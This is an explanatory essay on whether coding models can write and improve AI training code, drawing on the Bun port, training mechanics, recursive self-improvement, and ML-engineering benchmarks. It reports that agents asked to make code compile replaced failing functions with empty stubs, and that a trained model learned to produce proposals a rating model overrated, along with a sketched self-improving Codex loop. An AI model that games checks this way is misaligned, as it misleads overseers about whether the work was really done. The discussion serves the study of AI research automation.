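# Can an AI that writes ordinary software also write and improve the code that trains AI?

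## The inference and the three claims inside it

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write large working programs, and the companies that make them use them to write much of their own code. Some of that code produces new models. An engineer makes a neural network by running a training script, a program that feeds data to the network, measures its error and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 calls the growing delegation of this research work to AI systems "AI R&D automation".

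A training script is a program, just as a desktop application is, so a model that can write the application could in principle write the script. Perhaps it could also write a better script than people have, train a better model with it, and let that model repeat the process. This inference suggests that people could delegate much of AI training to AI. But the conclusion that such a model can produce better successors is a much larger claim than the near-truism that a training script is a program, and its parts need separate evidence.

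### What models can already build

In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to translate Bun, a tool he had created for running, testing and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. A coding agent is a language model set up to read files, edit code, run it and react to the results over many steps. The ordinary code around the model that makes this possible (prompts, tools, memory, control flow) is its scaffold. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers release memory by hand in Zig, and many of Bun's crashes came from releasing memory twice or using it after release. Rust catches most such mistakes before the program runs. The translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

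Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how patterns in Zig should map to Rust. He had it save the answers as a guide, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows. In a typical one, one instance of the model wrote code, two others looked only for reasons to reject it, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 instances worked at once. The first attempt to compile the translated code produced about 16,000 errors. The workflows treated these as a list of jobs, then did the same with failing tests. Sumner merged the result once the whole test suite passed on every platform. He put the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and counted 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed.

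Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used, so he has a stake in what he reports. Outsiders can check some of his account. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his machine and found a Bun version number newer than the latest full release, which fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code has run on the Rust port since June.

The port also had something close to an answer key. The Zig code defined what each function should do, and Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks, works regardless of the language Bun is written in. Even so, a person had to check how the agents interpreted their goal. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they began replacing the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. He tightened the reviewers' instructions, and the agents stopped within hours.

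One port by one expert is weak evidence about models in general. A broader measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if a model can complete it at a stated success rate. In June 2026 the Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* cited measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that put the time horizon at a little under an hour for Anthropic's models of early 2025 and more than a working day for its latest.

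### What a training script does

Suppose the aim is a network that predicts how a text continues. A basic training script goes through these steps:

1. Load data. The script reads a batch of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Predict. It passes the batch through the network, which returns, for each position in the text, a probability for every token that might come next.
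3. Compute the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual choice here is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the batch. If p is 0.25 the loss is about 1.39; if p is 0.5 it is about 0.69.
4. Compute the gradients. For each weight w, the gradient ∂L/∂w tells how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Standard software libraries work this out automatically, going backwards through the network from the loss.
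5. Update the weights. The simplest rule is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineer picks. With η at 0.001, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.498.
6. Evaluate. Every so often the script measures the loss on text that it has kept out of training, to see whether the network has learned anything general or has only memorised.
7. Save. The script writes the weights to a file, so that the run can resume after a crash and other programs can use the finished model.

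Then it fetches the next batch. The online introduction *Understanding AI* likens the process to a big "for loop", a programmer's term for instructions that repeat, with the weights adjusted slightly on each pass. In pretraining, companies run a loop like this for a long time on very large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, where the training signal is a score for the model's attempt at a task instead of a known next token. Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation available or used, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time.

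The seven steps contain no French, chemistry or Rust. A script like this produces one model from legal documents and another from poetry, and what each model learns is stored in its weights. These are numbers, and Meta's Llama, for example, comes in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion of them. People don't write the weights themselves and can't read through them to correct a line, as they could in an application's code.

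This matters for the inference. When a programmer edits a desktop application, the application changes the next time it starts. An edit to a training script leaves every existing model exactly as it was; somebody has to run the script again, and pay for the compute, before the edit has any effect on what a model can do. The Bun port is a neat illustration, because Claude Code runs on Bun. Claude had in effect rewritten a piece of its own scaffold. Claude Code then started about 10% faster on Linux, and the weights of the model inside it stayed the same. (A possible exception to the rule comes from a preprint covered in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), in which a model edited some of its weights directly, without a training run. The newspaper found no independent replication.)

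### Good's argument and a loop built on Codex

The idea that a machine might take over its own design is much older than language models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a 1965 version by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine "could design even better machines", and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

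Good's conclusion follows quickly because he assumes a machine that beats people at everything, which by definition includes AI research. An argument that starts from an AI's ability to write desktop applications assumes only that the AI is good at software, so it still has to show that this skill is enough for AI research.

A commenter on an internet forum once sketched how it might be, using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. The sketch is a program that repeats four steps:

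1. Give Codex its own source code and ask it to make the model perform better and run more efficiently.
2. Train a new version of Codex with the edited code.
3. Run tests and benchmarks on the new version, and keep it if it really is better.
4. Start again with whichever version won.

The commenter conceded that Codex was nowhere near good enough for this, and that the benchmarks would have to include very hard tasks so that an improving model would still have room to score higher. But the commenter could not see why the loop should need a different kind of model.

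### Write, improve, recurse

That loop depends on three claims, and it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. The first is that a model can *write* working training code. For this it needs to know a programming language, the libraries that compute gradients, and a recipe that other people have already found to work. The code has to run, and the loss has to fall about as it does with a competent person's script. Skill at writing desktop applications carries over to most of this.

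The comparison between old and new versions brings in the claim that a model can *improve* training code. The model has no existing recipe to follow, so it has to guess which of many possible changes will help. Testing a change generally means training one network with it and another without it, which takes compute. Benchmark scores also vary a little between runs by chance, so a small gain may not be real. This work requires research judgment, which is the ability to choose what to try, recognise a failing line of work and tell a real result from a false one. Some improvements require less of it. If an edit only makes the same calculation run faster, the new output can be checked against the old, much as Bun's tests were used to check the port. There is no such reference output for an edit that changes how the network learns.

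*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), surveys 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. Its definition includes this dependence, since a new version is "better" only according to some evaluator, which may be a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a human rater. In their reading of the literature, demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where a formal verifier can check the answer and weakest where the model's own judgment is the only check. The survey covers published work, so it misses most of what happens inside the leading companies, but the pattern fits the Bun episode, where "make it compile" was a poor evaluator and the full test suite was a good one.

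One of the three claims is that improvements can *recurse*, meaning that they feed back into better models, round after round, without people. This requires the new model to be better at improving training code, which a higher score in chemistry does not guarantee. The gains also must not shrink too quickly. If the first round makes the model 10% better by some measure, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain never gets much past 21%, however many rounds are run. Finally, the AI has to take over every job that people do between rounds, including deciding what counts as better.

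That last job is easy to overlook in the Codex loop because its author took the benchmarks as given. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and expect it to converge. Once a model passes every test, the loop has no basis for selecting a better one until somebody writes harder tests. A system that also rewrote its own tests would be doing what they call "open-ended recursive self-improvement". Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, usually with a person auditing the outcome.

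How far coding skill supports these claims depends partly on what AI research consists of. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* explicitly asks readers to accept that AI research is largely work such as optimising complex software, designing and testing training experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this work reduces to software engineering. That seems right for optimising software and building interfaces. It is less clear for experiments, because they involve choosing which ones deserve the compute as well as coding them, and that choice isn't software engineering.

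The Hindustan Times article has a longer list of the jobs behind a new model. Data scientists work on theory and coders put it into practice. Systems engineers turn small trial models into full-scale ones, other staff look for new sources of data or ways to generate it, and safety teams check what comes out of training. The article suggests it may be some time before an AI can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. But views about which jobs are safe from AI date quickly. The article also notes that designing new algorithms looked like one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began to do it.

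### Two meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The AI Security Institute uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) only for the full automation of AI research and development, with no human intervention. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use it more broadly in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They apply it to AI systems that contribute to their own improvement, even if people are involved at every stage.

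Companies differ in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, found that some leading AI companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others mean a fully autonomous process. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", and added that the process was not yet fully automated. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to "full RSI", using "full" to mark the stricter sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a modest kind of RSI has gone on for years, with people using one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

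A company that announces recursive self-improvement may therefore be claiming only that its models write training code while its engineers decide what to do with it. No publicly disclosed system yet fits the strict meaning. Sarma and colleagues know of none that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and the AI Security Institute's description from the end of November 2026 says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

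The share of work that a company delegates to AI also doesn't determine its uplift, which is how many times faster people or an organisation work with AI than without it. If models write nearly all the code but experiments have to wait for chips, the share is high and the uplift may be small. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting from the leading companies on how much of their research they have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements to their models began as an AI system's idea.

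## Is training code harder or easier to write than ordinary software?

One argument from 2021 is that a model would find training code easier to write than desktop applications, even though far fewer people write it. The argument comes from an online discussion of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters (weights), whose skill at writing code had surprised some of the participants.

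The writer argued that models could already produce short, self-contained scripts, but that professional programmers spend most of their time maintaining existing systems, with work such as tracking down rare bugs, untangling interactions between components and keeping up with changing requirements. A tool that gets 99% of this right may save little time, because someone still has to check everything to find the remaining 1%. By Amdahl's law, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the gain on the whole. On the writer's own website, for example, the pop-up previews of Wikipedia articles had gone through eight complete implementations, and the eighth was very similar to the first. None of the code was difficult, and the time went on finding out what the pop-ups should do.

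The writer thought deep-learning code, which trains neural networks with many layers, was much simpler in this respect. The information a model gains from training is stored in its weights, so the program that trains it can be a few hundred lines long and depend on little else. Several breakthroughs in the field changed only a few of those lines. In the table, x is the input to a step in the network and f(x) is the step's output.

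| Change | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU activation | 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | max(0, x) | Gradients no longer fade at every layer |
| Better initialisation | random starting weights of an arbitrary size | random starting weights with a spread of about 1/√n, for n inputs | Signals neither explode nor die out on their way through |
| Residual connection | f(x) | x + f(x) | Gradients can bypass a layer, so much deeper networks train |
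| Normalisation | f(x) | f(x) divided by its typical size | Numbers stay in a workable range |

The first row shows how much one line of code can affect training. The older function's slope is never more than 0.25, so, ignoring the weights, passing a gradient back through ten layers multiplies it by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth. The early layers then hardly learn. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink the gradient for those inputs.

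The writer therefore predicted that a code-writing model might be nearly useless for fixing bugs in production software but still very valuable for proposing and ranking changes to a learning algorithm, where one good edit makes up for many bad ones. The writer found this uncomfortable because a system could look useless until somebody fixed the last line, so there would be no warning.

The part of the prediction about maintenance is out of date. Three years later, a reader returned to the discussion and reported that a coding tool, given the bug report and the right file, often fixed a bug on the first attempt. The agents that ported Bun worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. The other part of the prediction, that training code is a good target for a model because it is short, still needs testing.

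### Short programs can be hard to find

The estimate cited in the 2021 argument comes from Arora and Zhang (2021). *Rip van Winkle's Razor* estimates that 1,032 bits, as much as 129 characters of plain text, are enough to describe ResNet-152, a 152-layer image classifier with residual connections that had once led its field. (Under a different way of counting the bits in English, the estimate is 729.) Arora and Zhang wanted to know how far researchers had overfitted their models to a shared test set, so they imagined a referee who knows everything humanity knew about mathematics and deep learning when the test set was created, and nothing since. The description only has to give this referee enough to reproduce the result. For example, it can include "Train with momentum 0.9" without explaining momentum, which is older than the test set, but it has to spell out batch normalisation, which came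 later.

The 1,032 bits therefore measure how little information an expert needs, but they don't show how long it takes to find the right message. There are 2^1,032 possible messages of that length, a number with 311 digits.

Real, Liang and colleagues at Google searched a space of this kind in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Each candidate program had three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the answer. The programs were built from 65 operations from roughly high-school mathematics, with no derivatives or ready-made network layers. The team first generated programs at random and tested how well they fit a simple linear relationship. Even after the team fixed the length of each part and removed every unnecessary operation, only about one program in 10 million did better than a standard hand-written method. For other tasks the team considered trivial, good programs could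 be as rare as one in 10¹².

Evolutionary search did better. The system kept a population of programs and repeatedly dropped the oldest, picked a few at random, copied the best of those and changed the copy slightly, for example by inserting an instruction or swapping an argument. On data labelled by small neural networks, the system found a two-layer network with ReLU and the code for computing its gradients, which nobody had supplied. Real and colleagues then allowed more operations and had the programs distinguish pairs of classes from a collection of tiny photographs. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on unseen images, against 82.2% for a two-layer network designed by hand. It used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, including normalised gradients and a form of weight averaging.

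That experiment needed an enormous number of trials. It ran 10,000 processes, typically for five days, and could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so a run could get through something like 10¹³ programs. The search was also limited by how people had designed it. Programs handled one example at a time, so they couldn't express batch normalisation, which works across a batch. They also couldn't express convolution, the basic operation of most image networks at the time. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a later search that concentrated on the rule for updating the weights. Its search space was still infinite and sparse, but it found a useful new rule, Lion, which needs less memory.

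A language model doesn't have to start from random instructions, a point already made in the 2021 argument. If it has read a great deal of code, it has already learned what a valid program looks like, so trials are needed only to choose between plausible edits. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this directly. The researchers had models propose changes to the recipe for training a small language model, had another model implement each proposal, and trained the result from scratch to see whether the loss was lower than with the original recipe. On ordinary next-token models, 70% of the proposals from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, made things worse. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the figure was 53%, and it fell to 30% when the prompt included the results of 300 earlier experiments.

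These odds are far better than one success in 10 million. The comparison overstates the language models' ability, though, because an edit to a working recipe has a fair chance of helping a little, while a program written from scratch must first work at all. The gains were also small. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered the loss by an average of 0.0065 bits per byte of text.

Lin and colleagues also tested ranking, the use that the 2021 argument singled out. With real experimental results in its prompt, GPT-6 Sol predicted which of two untried changes would turn out better. It was right 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That edge is useful when each trial takes a lot of compute, but it can disappear if the prompt isn't updated with new results. In one variant, the team trained Qwen to make proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly, without adding any new results to the prompt.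 Qwen learned to produce proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated, and the accuracy of the ratings eventually fell to 37%. For one family of models, an optimiser change that actually raised the loss grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals.

Models have become good at maintaining software, where compilers and test suites can check their work, but their proposals for changing a learning algorithm are only moderately better than chance. This is more or less the reverse of the order the writer expected in 2021. The shortness of training code helps less than it seemed to, because the hard part is choosing which line to write.

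### Failure without an error message

Training code usually fails without any obvious sign that something is wrong. Ordinary software can also fail quietly, for example by rounding an invoice the wrong way, but other faults, such as a broken button, are obvious to the first person who encounters them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the quiet failure of training code one of two starting points for his guide for practitioners, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). For example, a script might mirror some of its images to get more training examples, but the programmer forgets to mirror the labels. The network may still work fairly well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored images and flip its own answers. In Karpathy's experience, a misconfigured network usually still trains but performs slightly worse than it should.

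One of his other examples is easy to follow in numbers. Take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size that OpenAI used for GPT-2. Before training, the network has no reason to prefer any token, so each gets a probability of about 1/50,257 and the loss should start near ln(50,257), which is about 10.8. The script then has to pair every token in the text with the one that follows it:

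| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reads | the | cat | sat | on | the |
| Correct targets | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
| Targets without the shift | the | cat | sat | on | the |

If the programmer forgets to shift the targets by one position, the network only has to copy the token it has just read. The loss starts at 10.8, as it should, and falls towards zero. The loss on held-out text also falls, because the evaluation normally uses the same unshifted targets. Nothing crashes, and the chart looks like that of a very successful training run. An experienced person would be suspicious, since nobody can predict every next word of ordinary text, but an agent told to get the loss as low as possible may not be. The fault becomes obvious only when somebody asks the model to continue a sentence and it repeats the last word.

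Most of Karpathy's guide consists of good defences against silent failures. Two of them are to check the starting loss against the value that theory predicts, and to train on a single tiny batch until the loss is close to its minimum, which usually isn't possible if the network's parts are connected incorrectly. The script with unshifted targets passes both checks. It fails a third, which uses gradients to trace the inputs that affect each prediction. The prediction for a position may depend only on earlier tokens, but here the prediction of "cat" depends on "cat" itself. A coding agent can run all three checks quickly and as often as needed. For familiar bugs, then, silent failure is a reason to test carefully but hardly an obstacle in principle.

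Faults that harm training only slightly are harder to detect, because nobody knows what loss a correct script would have reached. This matters most for new ideas. If a researcher implements a clever change and the loss comes out slightly higher, the idea may be bad or the code may have a mistake in it, and the researcher can't tell which from the loss alone. Even very capable teams struggle with subtle faults. According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking training runs, OpenAI's account of how it trained GPT-4.5 described a rare fault in how the code fell back on `torch.sum`, a standard function that adds up numbers. The fault led to silent errors that took extensive debugging to isolate. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT-4.5*, a page of online notes on the same account, recalled a crash that happened only once in every hundred or every thousand steps, which made it "very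 easy to dismiss".

### The price of an answer

Testing an edit that changes how a network learns takes a training run, and there is a standard rule for the cost:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations the training loop performs per weight for each token. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients in the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

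One of the small models in Lin and colleagues' experiments had 486 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 4.86×10⁸ × 8×10⁹, or about 2.3×10¹⁹ FLOP. The run used about 45 hours on a B200, a processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes for training AI models, and cost about $640 at the price the team assumed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a million times more.

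One trial costs only a few hundred dollars, but learning by trial and error takes many trials. Lin and colleagues calculated that teaching a model to propose better changes with an ordinary reinforcement learning setup would take 25,600 trials. At 45 GPU-hours each, that is 1.15 million GPU-hours and more than $16 million, and the proposals would be for quite small models. Frontier companies spend far more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

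Researchers can do fewer of these runs. The ranking experiment above was part of an attempt to do so, in which GPT-6 Sol's predictions replaced most of the real trials and the team regularly ran some of the highest-rated proposals to correct the predictions. With 200 real runs and a total cost of about $56,000, the much smaller Qwen model learned to make proposals that lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, more than twice GPT-6 Sol's average, though about 39% of its proposals still did harm. This suggests that a model can learn some research judgment from experience fairly cheaply. But all of those experiments involved small models, and the research aims to improve large ones.

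### Gains that vanish at scale

Researchers usually test changes on small models and apply the ones that work to larger models, since hardly anyone can afford to test at full size. This depends on the gain holding in the larger model, and sometimes it doesn't. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied one of the few-line changes in the table above, the size of the random starting weights. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, they reduced the spread of those weights from the standard value of about 0.022 to about 0.0005. This lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion, and most researchers would have dropped the idea at that point.

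Hang and colleagues looked for the cause and found part of it in the normalisation step, which divides the numbers passing through the network by

√(σ² + ε)

where σ² is their average square and ε is a tiny constant, commonly 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. With the smaller starting weights, σ² is only about 2.4×10⁻⁷. The "tiny" constant is then some 40 times larger than the quantity it is supposed to protect, and the step no longer normalises anything. Setting ε to 10⁻¹² lowered the loss of the larger model by about 0.038. The rest of the problem was that the model paid too much attention to the first token of any text, and an extra gate on the attention mechanism brought a further 0.047. With both repairs in place, the benefit of small starting weights persisted as the models grew, across the sizes that the team tested.

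This case supports the 2021 argument in that the edits are tiny, just two constants and a gate, but it also shows why such edits are hard to find. With the standard starting weights, the two repairs improved the result by only about 0.001 and 0.004. Small starting weights without the repairs improved it by 0.003. All three together improved it by nearly 0.09. An agent that tested one change at a time on the larger model and kept only what clearly helped would probably have discarded all three. The team found the combination by investigating why a promising result had faded.

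Small experiments can also mislead because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that an engineer picks before a run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Small-Scale Experiments* by training models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, and at 134 million parameters, 28% did. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they saw no regular relation between size and loss. They could see a rough one with 64 combinations, but needed 256 for an accurate one. A researcher who tries only a few combinations may therefore reject a good idea because those settings happened to suit the old design better.

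Researchers once spent nearly three years on a question of this sort, about a change that amounts to moving a line or two of code. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, originally had its normalisation step after each layer's output joined the main path through the network. In 2018 researchers moved the step in front of the layer. A year later an influential study found the new position better in most settings but the old one better for machine translation with plenty of data. The question was settled only in 2020, after a theoretical analysis.

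Lourie and colleagues recovered the accepted answer with models of 4 to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, and a single billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 65,536 of those small runs. This is good news for automation, because an agent will do the patient work that people skip, such as running hundreds of configurations and recording each one.

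However, the experiments alone didn't settle which position was better. When the team extrapolated the results for each position separately, the old one eventually overtook the new one, at sizes far beyond any model they had trained. When they assumed that both would approach the same minimum loss, the new position stayed ahead. They preferred the new position partly because the old one had been harder to tune at every stage, a judgment based on all the evidence. Their method also requires the training data to stay the same, because two models with equal loss have similar abilities only if they learned from the same data. Research on the data itself has no comparable shortcut yet, and OpenAI's staff said that with GPT-4.5, data had begun to limit them more than compute in some respects.

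### The short script inside a large system

The few hundred lines of code in the 2021 argument can train a model on one machine. A frontier run spreads the same loop over tens of thousands of GPUs, which have to exchange gradients after every step, and at that size failures are frequent. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of the stops were unexpected, roughly one every three hours. Known or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected stops.

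Larger clusters make this worse. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate from Meta's production data that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. If all the GPUs must stop and restart together, which takes up to 10 minutes, the cluster does useful work only 44% of the time.

When a training run goes wrong, the cause may be the idea, the code or a chip. A faulty chip sometimes produces a wrong number without reporting any error, which engineers call silent data corruption, and reading the code cannot reveal it. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven machines, and the investigations took between several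 hours and several days. In one case of silent corruption, the engineers traced the problem to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped.

The software also needs constant upkeep. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, keeps its own version of an open-source training library, adapted to the chips in its machines. In seven weeks it merged 46 rounds of changes from the original project, any of which could have altered the sequence of random numbers and therefore the results.

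Much of this work is already automatic, which weakens the objection. In the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, people had to intervene significantly only three times. Salpekar and colleagues tested a diagnostic tool by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of them. To catch bad merges, Argonne trains for 50 steps after each one and checks that the loss, the size of the gradients and the peak memory match the earlier values bit for bit. If they differ, its engineers search for the change responsible. This check gives a coding agent as clear a target as Bun's test suite did. A researcher with an idea for a better learning rule can also try it on one GPU and leave the cluster to others.

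The idea and the machinery are not fully separate, though. To avoid the long restarts, Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups that can carry on while a broken group recovers, which raised useful time from 44% to 80%. But the amount of data behind each update then varied with the failures, so the engineering fix changed the learning process. The team had to show that the finished model would be just as good, which it did by extrapolating from experiments on 256 GPUs. A bit-for-bit comparison doesn't help with a change like this because the numbers are bound to differ, so somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

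## Scored tests of writing and speeding up training code

In many experiments, an agent receives a machine learning task and a program scores the result. The score may be the accuracy of the network the agent trains, its final loss, or the training time. No person has to judge the work, so researchers can repeat the test with every new model.

### Does skill at ordinary software carry over?

Models that do better on ordinary software generally do better on machine learning tasks too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on regularities of this kind. It gives each model one number for ability, C, and each benchmark one number for difficulty, D, and picks them so that

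expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models really got. Here a describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. If skill at coding and skill at machine learning were unrelated, a single C per model would predict both badly.

A correlation across models doesn't prove that the two tasks need the same skill, though. Newer models usually get more compute, data and post-training, so nearly all their scores rise together. A company may also have trained the same model separately on each kind of task.

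Comparing two models with the same overall ability is more informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on abilities and safety released with the model, gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1 on the company's own version of the index and Claude Mythos 5 a score of 161.3. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two are level. The table compares them on tasks from Anthropic's internal tests and includes the earlier Opus 4.6. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip.

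| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up code that trains a small language model | 34× | 69.6× | 68.5× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
| The same, starting from optimised code | – | 8.4× | 14.2× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
| Speed up a kernel (best attempt) | 190× | 431× | 449× | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.86 | 4.51 | 5.68 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
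| Train a controller for a four-legged robot (score) | 21.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 in 4 hours |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language (hard tests passed) | 65.8% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% in 40 hours |

Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 on the compiler, the only piece of ordinary software in the table, but Opus 5 did much better at speeding up training code that was already fast. There is only one task of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. Even so, you can't tell from a single ability score which model is better at training code.

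Anthropic found a similar result when it tested Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix a real bug in an open-source program and pass the project's tests, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 on average, roughly as many as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet it improved markedly on tasks that involve optimising machine learning code. Faults in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain the flat score, because a score can stop rising once many of the remaining problems have no fair solution. On another set of small research tasks, Opus 4.6 improved very little overall (0.612 against 0.604), and its largest gains were on tasks that involved prompting or fine-tuning small language models.

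So general ability largely carries over, but a model's record on bug fixes only roughly predicts how well it will do on a training script. A better test of transfer would change one skill and measure whether the other changes too. Work on Kaggle competitions comes closer to this.

### Kaggle competitions

On Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, an organiser publishes a dataset and a question, keeps some of the answers secret and ranks contestants by how well their programs predict them. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for AI agents built from 75 past competitions. The agent reads the competition's description, prepares the data, chooses a type of model, writes and runs the training code, and submits a file of predictions. The main score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal against the original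 human entrants. A bronze requires finishing in the top 10% if 1,000 or more teams entered, or the top 40% if fewer than 250 did.

The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. According to *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), which uses the benchmark for comparison, a person can solve the easy ones in under 2 hours and the medium ones in 2 to 10 hours, while the hard ones take longer. *The FM Agent* (2025) counts 22 easy, 38 medium and 15 hard competitions. In one hard competition, contestants had to find traces of ink in scans of ancient scrolls buried by Vesuvius.

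When the benchmark came out in October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, earning a medal in 16.9% of the competitions with a scaffold called AIDE and up to 24 hours for each. A year later, *The FM Agent* reported that its agent submitted a valid entry almost every time. This is good evidence that models can write working training code, at least for problems of this size, because a valid entry requires the whole chain from raw data to predictions to run without a person's help.

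A medal is harder to interpret. The human entrants competed years ago, and programming libraries and pretrained networks have improved since then, so the same rank takes less skill today. Many winners also explained their methods online, so a model's pretraining data could include those explanations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, OpenAI ran a plagiarism detector on the agents' entries and did experiments to look for such effects. A detector can catch copied code, but it can't catch the advantage a model gets if its training data showed which kind of network won. Results also vary so much between runs that the instructions published with *MLE-bench* recommend running each agent at least three times.

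### A model trained for the job

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), by researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes an attempt to train a model specifically for machine learning engineering. The team started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and assembled 5,758 tasks, each with data, hidden answers and a scoring program. They left out competitions that overlapped with MLE-bench.

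The model learned four operations on programs. It could draft a new solution, improve an existing one, debug one that had failed, or combine two into one. After each operation the system ran the resulting program and recorded its score. In outline, the training then minimised

−w(s) ln g(p)

where p is the program, s its score, w(s) a weight that depends on how good the score was, and g(p) the probability that the model gave to writing that program in that situation. This is the −ln p of an ordinary training script with a weight in front of it, so the model becomes more likely to write the kind of program that scored well.

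When the finished model works on a new task, a search procedure selects an earlier program and an operation to apply to it. The selection depends on how well the program performs, how much progress its line of attempts has made, and how much it differs from the other programs. The procedure therefore doesn't always build on the current best, and a promising idea can survive a poor first result.

The team tested the model on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 easy competitions, allowing 12 hours per competition on one RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gaming PCs, and using only 12 gigabytes of its memory. With the same search procedure, the original Qwen model won medals in 39.4% of attempts and the trained one in 60.6%. These percentages fit three attempts at each competition, or 66 attempts, with 26 medals before training and 40 after. An enhanced search procedure raised the figure to 71.2%, or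 47 medals. That put the small model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its Codex scaffold and close to GPT-5.6 Sol and to Kimi K3, which has 80 times as many parameters. The gain from the better search is seven medals, so more runs would be needed to measure it precisely.

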